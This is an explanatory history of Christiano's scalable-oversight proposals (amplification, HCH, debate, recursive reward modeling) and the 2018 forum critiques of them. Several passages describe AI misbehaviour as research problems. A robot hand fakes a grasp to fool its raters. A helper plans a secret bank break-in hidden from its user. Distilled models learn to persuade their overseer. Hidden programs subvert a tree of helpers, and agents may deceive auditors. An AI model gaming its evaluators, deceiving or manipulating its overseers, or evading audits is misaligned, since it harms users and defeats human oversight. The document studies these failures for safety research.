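# From alignment blog posts to the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modeling

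## What were the blog posts and the three 2018 papers?

Between 2014 and 2018 the American researcher Paul Christiano wrote a long series of blog posts on a practical question in AI safety, how people can train an AI system to do work that they cannot check themselves. Other researchers criticised, extended and explained his answers, mostly in comment threads. In 2018 three papers presented the resulting ideas to machine learning researchers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and that the winner receive a reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) proposed that a person work with several copies of an AI system to produce the answers that the system learns from. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues,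 November 2018) proposed training AI assistants that help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

The first two papers came from the AI laboratory OpenAI and the third from DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London. All three are preprints, posted without peer review on arXiv, an online archive of research papers.

### The missing training signal

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training means changing those numbers until the model's output scores well, and researchers call the score the training signal. Mathematical work in the field usually assumes that this signal is available, but as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out, it has to come from somewhere.

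Supervised learning trains a model on correct answers. For example, people label thousands of photographs, and training adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. An agent (a system that acts step by step in some environment) receives a number, the reward, after each step, and training pushes it towards actions that earn more reward over time. This method suits games because games already have scores. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg don't, and a programmer who tries to write a scoring rule for them may end up rewarding the wrong thing.

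Learning from human preferences fills part of that gap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour provides clips for more comparisons.

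The link between rewards and choices is a simple formula. Let R1 and R2 be the predicted rewards summed over the first and the second clip. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

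The method needed little human work. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments took the human raters between 30 minutes and five hours. The best-known result is a simulated robot's backflip, a movement that people can recognise but can hardly demonstrate in a body so unlike their own. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took the evaluator less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a reward by hand took the researchers two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

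This approach depends on evaluators being able to judge what they see, however. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. They could do so because they recognized that the grasp wasn't real, which perhaps nobody would have noticed in a harder task.

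All the texts share this supervision problem, which Irving and colleagues describe using three levels of task difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can still judge the result, as with the backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it explained, because the flaws are too subtle. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the debate paper, gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues list economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network, and call such tasks "beyond human scale".

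The amplification paper explains why two obvious ways around the difficulty are unsatisfactory. The first is to wait for results. Several years of economic growth do reveal something about an economic policy, but a system that gets feedback only every few years learns very slowly. The second is to reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction instead of long-term benefit to society. A system that pursues satisfaction scores hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

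### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Christiano's own answer was to have the system itself give the person more help as it grows more capable. The overseer is the person who supplies the training signal, alone or with AI assistance.

In amplification, an overseer uses several copies of an AI system so that together they answer better than one copy could. OpenAI's October announcement used the example of how someone might break into a company's network of servers and routers. The overseer cannot answer this question in one go but can split it into subquestions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. This step is called decomposition. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the overseer combines their answers into an answer to the original question.

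The amplified system is slow, since every question takes a person's time and several runs of the model. So the next step, distillation, is to train a single model to reproduce the system's answers directly, without the person or the subquestions. The new model can handle the network question by itself, and copies of it can help the overseer with something larger, perhaps the security of a firm with forty such networks. Iterated amplification alternates amplification and distillation, using each new model to help train the next.

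At first the model answers at random, so it can't help the overseer. The overseer can then answer only questions that a person could answer unaided, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The model learns to copy those answers first, and later training builds on them.

The idea attracted attention because the amount of thinking the model imitates grows exponentially with each round. Suppose the model starts out answering simple questions as the overseer would alone, and the overseer always asks three subquestions. After one round, the new model imitates the thinking of four people, the overseer and three helpers. After two rounds it imitates 13, and after ten, 88,573. This count assumes that distillation loses nothing, which is far too optimistic for real training. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final agent approximates "an exponentially large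 team of copies of H", where H is the human expert.

For this to work, people must be able to break a hard task into clear smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. OpenAI stated both as assumptions. It is also unclear what happens to mistakes. Leike and colleagues raise this question about their own version of the scheme, in which a small error in one model could lead to a larger one in the next, or a careful training process might dampen it.

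HCH is the idealized end point of this process. Christiano introduced the name in a post of 29 January 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation is recursive too. In the network example, the helper who looks into the routers would be another Hugh, who could put subquestions to still more Hughs.

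Nobody can build HCH, but it precisely defines what a trained model should approximate. Christiano thought it was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also said it had plenty of problems. For example, he did not know whether trainable versions would be as capable as the learning methods they use.

### Who wrote where

Christiano published most of his posts on a blog on Medium, a publishing platform. He began using it as an experiment in December 2014, when he posted an essay there so that readers could comment sentence by sentence. He linked to the essay from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for technical work on AI alignment, where he wanted the broader discussion to stay.

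The essay describes what he called approval-directed agents, and Arbital's *Approval directed agents* preserves its full text. Hugh appears here too, as the overseer of an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano later used the broader term "act-based agent" for a system that chooses each action by what its overseer would want or approve of now and has no long-term goal of its own.

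Christiano himself noted the obvious problem that Hugh's limits become Arthur's, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. The essay's remedies include giving Hugh many assistants, letting Arthur advise Hugh while Hugh rates, and letting Arthur oversee a more powerful successor. The essay contains much of iterated amplification four years before the paper, but it has no training procedure or experiment.

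Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a community forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One post, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, intersperses a critic's objections with Christiano's replies. There were many such exchanges. The biography of Christiano on the EA Forum cites two catalogues that Issa Rice compiled in 2018, one of Christiano's discussions with Wei Dai and the other of those with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Other people also helped explain Christiano's ideas. In March 2018, habryka (2018) posted *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, which directed LessWrong readers to a summary on Christiano's blog by Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

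The laboratories became involved through people who moved between these settings. Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI to work on alignment, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him. By then DeepMind had a technical AI safety team, which Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described in *Learning through human feedback*, their announcement of joint work with OpenAI. The forums also shared news of the laboratories' work. The LessWrong link post *AI Safety via Debate* introduced the debate paper's three authors as "the OpenAI safety team".

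### From the first post to November 2018

Two earlier papers had already brought safety concerns into machine learning. The first was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, including Christiano at Berkeley. They described what might go wrong with an imaginary office-cleaning robot rather than argue from superintelligent machines, because scenarios about such machines can lead to imprecise speculation. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

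Their remaining problem, "scalable oversight", is the one relevant to Christiano's posts. Amodei and colleagues define it as a situation where the designer knows the right objective, or has some way of evaluating it, but cannot practically do so often. For example, the robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can ask people only occasionally whether they have lost anything. This problem is narrower than the one in the blog posts because it assumes an overseer who knows the answer when asked, while the overseer in the 2018 papers may not know it even with unlimited effort.

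Christiano's 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made real progress in reducing the amount of human feedback needed for training. Unlike the 2018 papers, it was published in the proceedings of the conference Neural Information Processing Systems. The conference version reports that about 0.1% of interactions needed feedback, while the preprint reports less than 1%. Needing less feedback does not help when the evaluator cannot judge the task, and that problem remained for the 2018 papers.

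The main dates are these:

- 1 December 2014: Christiano posts his essay on approval-directed agents.
- 2016: Christiano defines HCH (29 January) and writes about "capability amplification", his name at the time for the problem of turning a weak aligned policy into a stronger aligned one. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
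- 12 and 13 June 2017: DeepMind and OpenAI announce their work on human preferences.
- 5 March 2018: Cotra's summary reaches LessWrong.
- 3 May 2018: OpenAI announces debate.
- 22 October 2018: OpenAI announces iterated amplification.
- 19 November 2018: Leike and colleagues post the reward modeling paper. In the same month the Alignment Forum, a new site for alignment research, republishes Christiano's posts from 2014 and 2016.

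The papers were published in a different order from the one in which the ideas developed. The debate paper appeared more than five months before the amplification paper, although debate grew out of amplification. In October, OpenAI presented amplification as new and referred to debate as "our previous work". Leike and colleagues, whose paper came last, described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification.

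## How did the names for the proposal change?

Between 2014 and 2018, Christiano and his readers used eight names for parts or versions of his proposal, and these names refer to three kinds of things. "Approval-directed" and "act-based" describe a kind of agent, defined by how it chooses its actions once built. "Capability amplification" is a subproblem that one step of the training has to solve. The other five, from "ALBA" to "iterated amplification", are names for a training scheme. Readers often confused these, partly because Christiano built later names from earlier ones.

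### Names for a kind of agent

In December 2014 Christiano chose "approval-directed" as a contrast to "goal-directed". A goal-directed chess program makes whatever move it expects to win the game. An approval-directed program makes the move its overseer would rate highest, even when there is a stronger move that the overseer wouldn't appreciate.

The name "approval-directed agent" does not refer to training, and Christiano at first doubted that some kinds of training could produce such an agent. One was black-box search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave intelligently, without any understanding of how they work. He later added a note to the essay saying that such a search, or gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a neural network's numbers in small steps), could probably produce approval-directed agents after all. He must have written the note in 2016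 or earlier, because in it he hoped to publish a clearer account "by the end of 2016". This change of mind may explain why most of the later names describe training. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a copy of a follow-up essay, already assumes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and looks for a way to use it in line with the user's values.

"Act-based agent" is a broader term than "approval-directed agent", and the idea behind the older term stayed the same. In the essay preserved as Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano groups three kinds of learning system he had recently discussed. One, the approval-directed agent, does what its user would approve of, another does what the user would do, and the third serves the user's instrumental preferences, the things a person wants as a means to something else. He groups them because all three work from short-term preferences,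 and he credits the term to "Eliezer" (Eliezer Yudkowsky). The copy has no date, but the essay must be later than the one on approval.

Christiano admitted he couldn't say exactly what made a preference "narrow" enough. He gave the example of a machine choosing a chess move. Its user may have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), what follows (not losing the bishop), the game (winning it), or much later effects, such as living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent belongs somewhere near the start of this series, but he did not know where the important boundary lay.

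Act-based agents are limited by their users' foresight, just as Arthur was limited by Hugh's judgment. Christiano again proposed giving the user AI helpers. For this to work, someone has to explain how a person and AI helpers can make better decisions together than either could alone, and Christiano gave this problem its own name.

### Capability amplification, the subproblem

In his essay *Capability amplification*, dated 2 October 2016, Christiano asks how to use one policy, A, to build a better policy, A⁺. He counts one policy as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation they think might arise. A⁺ may take far more computing time than A. In his example, A runs for one second and A⁺ for a day.

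His small example is a question-answering system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still work it out by asking the system how to quantify solubility, and then how much salt (360 grams) and sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water. From these amounts, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

In October 2016, Christiano dropped two earlier names for the same process, "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", because they were too broad. People use "bootstrapping" for many things, and a policy can improve in ways other than capability, such as reliability and security. He wrote separate essays on "reliability amplification" and "security amplification". His slides from January 2017 still have the heading "Bootstrapping reward functions for RL" (reinforcement learning).

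Christiano meant capability amplification to be one part of a proposal, and expected to combine it with reinforcement learning, adversarial training (training on situations chosen to make the system fail) and methods for helping the overseer understand what the agent has done. He thought it was less tractable than his other research problems, "unlikely to be a good research direction for machine learning researchers" and better suited to people with a philosophical focus. Two years later, the term was used to name a machine learning paper.

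Others used "capability amplification" for the whole scheme, although it properly named only a part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published his critique of Christiano's approach on its blog on 19 May 2018 (MIRI, 2018). On LessWrong the same text is titled *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, but its first sentence refers readers to "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" for a description of the approach. A newcomer would have met all three names before reaching the first objection.

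### ALBA and benign model-free RL

ALBA was the name of a specific algorithm. The name was in use by January 2017, when slides by Christiano (2017) included the address of a code repository called ALBA. In the slides, Christiano explained that he wanted the algorithm to produce aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", because people have an incentive to skimp on alignment if the aligned version is much worse than the ordinary one. He therefore described his project as an "aligned analog of model-free RL". "Model-free" means that the agent does not first learn a model that predicts how its environment will respond.

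By 19 March 2017, two months later, this description had become a name, "benign model-free RL". Christiano explained that the name referred to a general strategy and that ALBA was one implementation of it. He considered the strategy much more important than the implementation.

The strategy combines reward learning, robustness and amplification. Reward learning trains a fast agent on a reward function learned from the overseer's judgments, and robustness means that the agent stays safe in unfamiliar situations. Amplification alternates with this training. "Benign" meant, roughly, that the system acquires no new preferences of its own as it becomes more capable.

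The other half of the name set a standard of performance, which was to match the best ordinary model-free agents without needing many more resources to train. Christiano gave an example of an overhead he would be happy with. In it, reward learning and robustness slow training by 10%. Training also calls on the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and each call uses as many resources as 1,000 runs. The calls therefore add another 10%, for a total overhead of 20%.

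The 2018 paper calls this same loop iterated amplification. Christiano (2018) confirmed the link when he collected his posts, writing in *Iterated Amplification* that the essay on benign model-free RL "describes iterated amplification" as an outline that leaves open which algorithms to use for reward learning, amplification and robustness. The overall plan therefore stayed the same between March 2017 and October 2018, but its description of how the fast model learns changed.

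### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano used an intermediate name, "iterated capability amplification", in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay of 19 October 2017. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learns to predict which moves it will eventually choose and which player will win. It uses these predictions to guide a search of 1,600 steps before each move, and training then teaches it to predict the outcome of the search directly. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which gives the program better results to learn from.

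Christiano proposed the same cycle with amplification in place of the search, so that the model learns to predict what the slower amplified system decides. In the March 2017 scheme, the overseer had supplied a reward function for the agent to maximize, so the training method changed along with the name. Christiano had also come to consider the design of a safe amplification step "a tractable problem today", which people could study with existing machine learning.

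The best-known name came from Cotra rather than Christiano. Her summary of his scheme, which reached LessWrong on 5 March 2018, says that she calls it "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) here". The word "here" suggests a convenient label for one article. Christiano's labels had mentioned only amplification, and her main addition was a name for the other half of the loop, distillation. In her account of AlphaGo Zero, the search amplifies the network, which in turn distills the search. She presented both steps as placeholders that nobody had yet fully specified.

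Cotra's exposition made the structure easier to see, but the distillation step covered more than one method. A model could imitate the overseer, or it could learn from rewards for individual choices that the overseer judged reasonable. A commenter on the republished summary thought that the first version was safe and the second was not, and asked for separate names, but the two versions still share one.

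The summary also assumes a more capable initial model than the later paper does. Cotra uses the example of a personal assistant and assumes that the first model already does the job almost as well as a person, whereas the model in OpenAI's account starts out answering at random. Commenters found Cotra's assumption misleading, and one reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

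In October 2018 OpenAI settled on the name "iterated amplification" in its paper and announcement. The name omits distillation, though the training still includes it. Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the announcement, sometimes shorten the name to "Amplification", which is also what one of the two steps is called. A week after the announcement, Christiano titled his collection of posts on the Alignment Forum "Iterated Amplification".

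People kept using Cotra's abbreviation, IDA, after the official name changed. A long 2020 guide to Christiano's research expanded IDA as "Iterated Amplification", and a reader pointed out that the D no longer stood for anything. The guide's writer had kept the abbreviation because it was the one people used most.

### From "AI control" to "AI alignment"

The name of the field was changing at the same time. Christiano used the term "AI control" in his earlier essays. In *Research directions in AI control*, on Arbital, he looks for approaches to control that apply to existing AI techniques and keep working as those techniques improve. On 19 November 2016 he devoted an essay to the competing terms, *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*.

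Christiano moved from "AI control" to "AI alignment" gradually. In March 2017 he was still writing about "solving AI control". By October 2018 his collection included the titles "Prosaic AI alignment", "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" and "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment". The last of these seems to be the essay he had described in March 2017 as covering "three research areas in AI control", which suggests that its title changed before or during republication. The blog's name also changed, from "ai-control" in his note on the approval essay to ai-alignment.com in the preface to the 2018 collection. He did not update the old texts throughout, so the essay on benign model-free RL still uses "AI control" in the version republished on the Alignment Forum.

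Christiano used "alignment" in more than one sense. *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research funding, defines it as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". The preface to the 2018 collection describes the aim as an AI that is "actually trying to do what we want". An assistant that tries to book the right flight and picks the wrong airport is aligned in the second sense, but it hasn't advanced its user's interests. The second definition fits iterated amplification better, because Christiano did not claim that the method would prevent every harmful mistake.

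### A confusion in November 2018

The shifting terms caused confusion as soon as Leike and colleagues published their paper on reward modeling. In the forum discussion, a reader asked whether recursive reward modeling was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. One of the paper's authors replied that he was not entirely sure. While developing the idea, his group had understood amplification as something quite different, which their paper calls "imitating expert reasoning". He now had the impression that debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo all counted as amplification, and wrote that it was "not obvious" to him what didn't.

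Both sides had some basis in Christiano's writing. His March 2017 scheme trained agents on a learned reward, much as recursive reward modeling does. In his AlphaGo Zero essay, a model instead predicted the decisions of a slower process. A reader who knew only one version could reasonably fail to recognize the other.

Christiano cleared this up by defining iterated amplification more generally, as any procedure that combines a way of making an agent more capable with a way of using a strong expert to train an efficient agent, each feeding the other. His definition did not require a human overseer. Recursive reward modeling fits it, though he understood that the approach had been developed mostly independently. Debate does not obviously fit, even though he and Irving expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail. "Factored cognition" refers to ways of breaking reasoning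 into smaller tasks, which someone could use for the amplification step or study for other reasons.

He also acknowledged a drawback of such a broad name. He had introduced it as a tool for analysis, not to claim credit for every method it covered, but he now thought it had probably been naive to expect people to distinguish the two. The definition answered the reader's question and left "iterated amplification" as the name of both a family of methods and the particular method in OpenAI's paper.

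| Name | Date | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | December 2014 | Christiano's essay | An agent that takes the action its overseer would rate highest |
| Act-based agent | Undated, after December 2014 | Arbital | Any agent that serves its user's short-term preferences |
| Capability amplification | October 2016 | *Capability amplification* | The subproblem of using a policy to build a better one |
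| ALBA | By January 2017 | Slides by Christiano | A specific training algorithm |
| Benign model-free RL | March 2017 | Christiano's blog | The general strategy behind ALBA |
| Iterated capability amplification | October 2017 | *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* | The training loop, with a model that predicts the amplified decisions |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | March 2018 | Cotra's summary | The training loop, with a name for each step |
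| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | OpenAI's paper and Christiano and Amodei | The method in the paper, and later the whole family of such methods |

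## What did forum critics object to?

By early 2018 a handful of people knew Christiano's proposal well enough to criticize it in detail. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. He already had a list of possible problems, for example that some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to divide safely. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai, a regular commenter on his blog; $3,000 to the LessWrong user eric_langlois; and $2,000 to William Saunders, another participant in the discussions.

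Yudkowsky wrote his critique on 16 March 2018, two months before MIRI published it. Christiano's replies to other critics are scattered across comment threads, and the best guide to them is Zhu (2018), *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano had asked Alex Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts, and he endorsed the final version as a reasonable account of his views. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page lists the FAQ with a date of 1 July 2018 and 74 comments.

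### Can short pieces of thinking add up?

Yudkowsky doubted that people could get far on a hard problem if each spent only a short session on one piece of it. He imagined helpers who each work for a day at most, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses calculus to account for how the slope of the error changes. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let a beginner work with it.

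The one-day limit existed because training needs many examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

He also thought that the comparison with AlphaGo was misleading, because Go has an outside standard in whether a player wins or loses. He described a network whose Go moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. Someone could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, then run that for longer, and so on. If the original network stops improving after a certain number of steps, this scheme stops improving there too, since it has no outside signal of which moves win. Like this scheme, amplification relies on the judgment of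 whatever it amplifies.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected even people working in short stretches to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

Zhu's FAQ supports this with a calculation, which assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's doubt will reject the premise that more time always makes up for less insight. The example is also about one person who remembers what they have learned, while the day-long helpers keep starting afresh.

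Zhu answers the memory problem with a richer form of HCH, in which the people can message each other directly and write to a shared store. Most readers took HCH to mean the simpler tree, but by then Christiano meant the richer version. Zhu compares the people in it to ants in a colony and admits being confused about the details. The comparison is unlikely to reassure Yudkowsky, who feared the helpers would carry out a computation that none of them understood.

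Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, had found a related difficulty when the scheme was still called ALBA. In *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems*, she points out that someone has to decide what the system should remember from one episode to the next. A robot can keep all its photographs, but it can't keep the results of all possible computations, because it would have to run them first. The overseer therefore has to judge which results will be useful later, and the answer may depend on how the system thinks, just as one student's notes may be of little use to another. Taylor thought people could solve this step by step, with each trained system helping to choose what the next should store. Even so, she called it one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA and a good guess for where most of the alignment problem might be hidden in the scheme.

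Dai's example was translation. A translator draws on years of exposure to a language and can't put most of that knowledge into words. Translators need to see a whole sentence to use this knowledge, so a group of people who each handle a fragment, such as a single word, will translate worse than any one of them alone. Christiano conceded this but proposed to keep dividing tasks, accept the loss of some abilities, and have the system learn to use outside sources such as human translators.

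Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can decompose intellectual work, and suggested they look for simple tasks on which they expected experiments to give different results. Yudkowsky's own example, inventing a new algorithm, was unsuitable because it was far beyond the machine learning of the time. A research organisation called Ought had begun to collect data on how people divide up tasks, but the question was still open in 2018.

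### Good helpers, bad results

Yudkowsky argued that even if the pieces do add up, the combined system may not share the goals of the people in it. He reversed a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky held that the system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, and that the person therefore can't influence what it says.

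In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass on one another's phone numbers, none of whom understands the whole situation. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He reasoned that people's good intentions can affect only what they understand, so the members' good intentions can't affect anything that only the bureaucracy as a whole understands.

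Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat.

The second step is hard, even when each helper answers exactly what it was asked. Suppose a user wants help with their finances, and the overseer has to answer "What should the assistant do?" The overseer might first ask one helper "What does the user want?" and learn that the user wants more savings. The overseer then asks another helper "What behaviour is best according to those values?" This helper works out that secretly breaking into a bank would bring the largest gain, and that the user would stop it if they found out. So the best behaviour by those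 values includes hiding the plan from the user.

The two subquestions are Christiano's example of a decomposition that looks reasonable but goes wrong. It isn't "corrigible", his word for being disposed to help while keeping the user in control. When Dai asked what the overseer should do instead, Christiano changed the second question to something like "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" With this wording, the helper has to allow for the guess being wrong, so it has a reason to check with the user. Dai had thought the original wording already included such doubts, and thought most readers would have been confused as well. Christiano admitted he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible.

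Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought "preserving alignment" was the wrong goal. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can only sort their mail, but this is little evidence of how it would behave with more power. Armstrong accepted that some procedure could probably ensure that if one agent is aligned on its tasks, using the policies available to it, the next agent is also aligned on those same tasks using those same policies. But the next agent exists to take on new tasks using new policies, and the procedure does not ensure that it will be aligned when it does.

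He also argued that a helper often can't tell whether its small task is harmless. For example, a helper asked whether it is all right to run over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting would need to know if the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work.

Later in 2018 Armstrong reported that Christiano had confirmed a stronger definition. Under this definition, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and assesses the next agent in a way that preserves both alignment and that agent's own ability to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that this property can in principle pass from each agent to the next. He still expected that it would fail to carry over, be too narrow to be worth having, or already contain a full description of human values, which would make the chain of agents unnecessary.

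Christiano therefore conceded the general point in Dai's thread, writing that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned. He told Yudkowsky that if aligned agents did carry out unaligned optimization, "we're back to square one". The narrower claim, that some ways of combining agents are safe, became a research problem, which Zhu lists among the agenda's main open problems. Zhu asks whether people can decompose every important task "without effectively implementing an aligned AGI built out of human transistors".

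### What an imitation might contain

Yudkowsky did find one idea in the proposal exciting. A model that imitates a good person exactly has that person's good qualities and no hidden extras. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because testing that a program does what one wants doesn't rule out that it also does something else. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. In his example, a developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

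Exact imitation is extremely demanding, however. Beating Shuusaku, a celebrated Japanese Go player, is easier than imitating his play so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to imitate people exactly would probably have to be more capable than any of them, so the first step of the scheme would require someone to have already made a dangerously powerful system safe.

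Less exact imitation might be easier, but whether it can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent. But he didn't think people's inability to tell a model from a human was a reason to trust it, because anything extra in the model might be exactly what people can't detect.

Christiano recalled that his earlier remedy was to train a million different predictors in the hope that at least one was honest. Where their predictions differed, researchers would check them against real people and discard the bad predictors. Yudkowsky objected that this multiplies the computation required by a million. He also estimated that exposing a single bad predictor might take 14 million samples, each a day of human thought, or about 38,000 years of one person's time. Christiano guessed that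 a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. Training a million predictors was one of three options he had mentioned, and he had since become pessimistic about it.

He also gave up perfect imitation, the idea that Yudkowsky liked most. He wrote that it would solve the problem but that he didn't find it plausible. He relied instead on "informed oversight", in which a smarter overseer can see enough of a weaker agent's thinking to notice when an action serves some harmful purpose, and on techniques for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

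Zhu's FAQ explains that the agenda combines repeated imitation with rewards, though many people believe it uses only imitation. Imitation gets each new agent started, but most of the assurance that the agent will behave well comes from rewards. The amplified system occasionally audits the new agent's reasons for an action in great detail and punishes it severely if it finds deception. Because the new agent can't predict these audits, it should behave well all the time.

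The audit works only if the auditor can understand what it finds, and Christiano was working on this part of his agenda more than any other. The objection had led him to change what he relied on, but he had no working replacement. Yudkowsky's worry about hidden extras also applies to the audited agent.

### Errors and attacks that spread

Zhu worries that if a well-meaning assistant delegates to another well-meaning assistant, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one may have a badly distorted idea of what the user cares about. A commenter on Armstrong's later post raised the same worry about successive rounds of training. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, alignment has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller improvements make each new agent easier to check but require more rounds.

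The calculation assumes that nothing repairs errors, which Christiano disputed. He believed that corrigibility has a simple core and tends to correct itself. In his view, an agent that is cautious about whether it is helping will want to find its own mistakes, and so it becomes more cautious. He also thought that an AI could learn corrigibility without learning human values in detail, because even a rough idea of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated. If he was right, errors shrink over time and the commenter's arithmetic doesn't apply. Zhu reports that Christiano considered a better understanding of corrigibility one of his most important research directions, and would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be fragile.

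Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with than random error. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might turn one person in the tree against the task, and that person could then pass the argument or threat on to others. Dai, who had been concerned about this for some time, noted that Christiano's plans had moved from people thinking in a fairly safe simulated environment to people handling hostile messages from superintelligent AI systems under time pressure.

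Armstrong showed that manipulation could also arise without an attacker. In his example, an overseer runs several copies of an agent on a problem and stops as soon as one suggests a plan the overseer likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce likeable plans. After a few rounds, the most successful models may just be good at persuading the overseer. Armstrong thought researchers could easily fix this case. He was more concerned that others would keep turning up, since fixing problems until nobody can find another is a poor way to make a powerful system safe.

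Christiano's planned defence was to show each person very little at a time, because he thought a short message couldn't do much harm to its reader. In the prize thread, eric_langlois argued that this protects the individuals but not the system. A system that can answer general questions can probably also run arbitrary programs, as many simple computing systems can by accident. An attacker could then hide a program in the input and have the whole tree carry it out, even though every person in it behaved correctly. Hackers already do something similar when they take over a program by making it run pieces of its own code in an order they choose. Saunders added that people who see only fragments may also be worse at noticing an attack.

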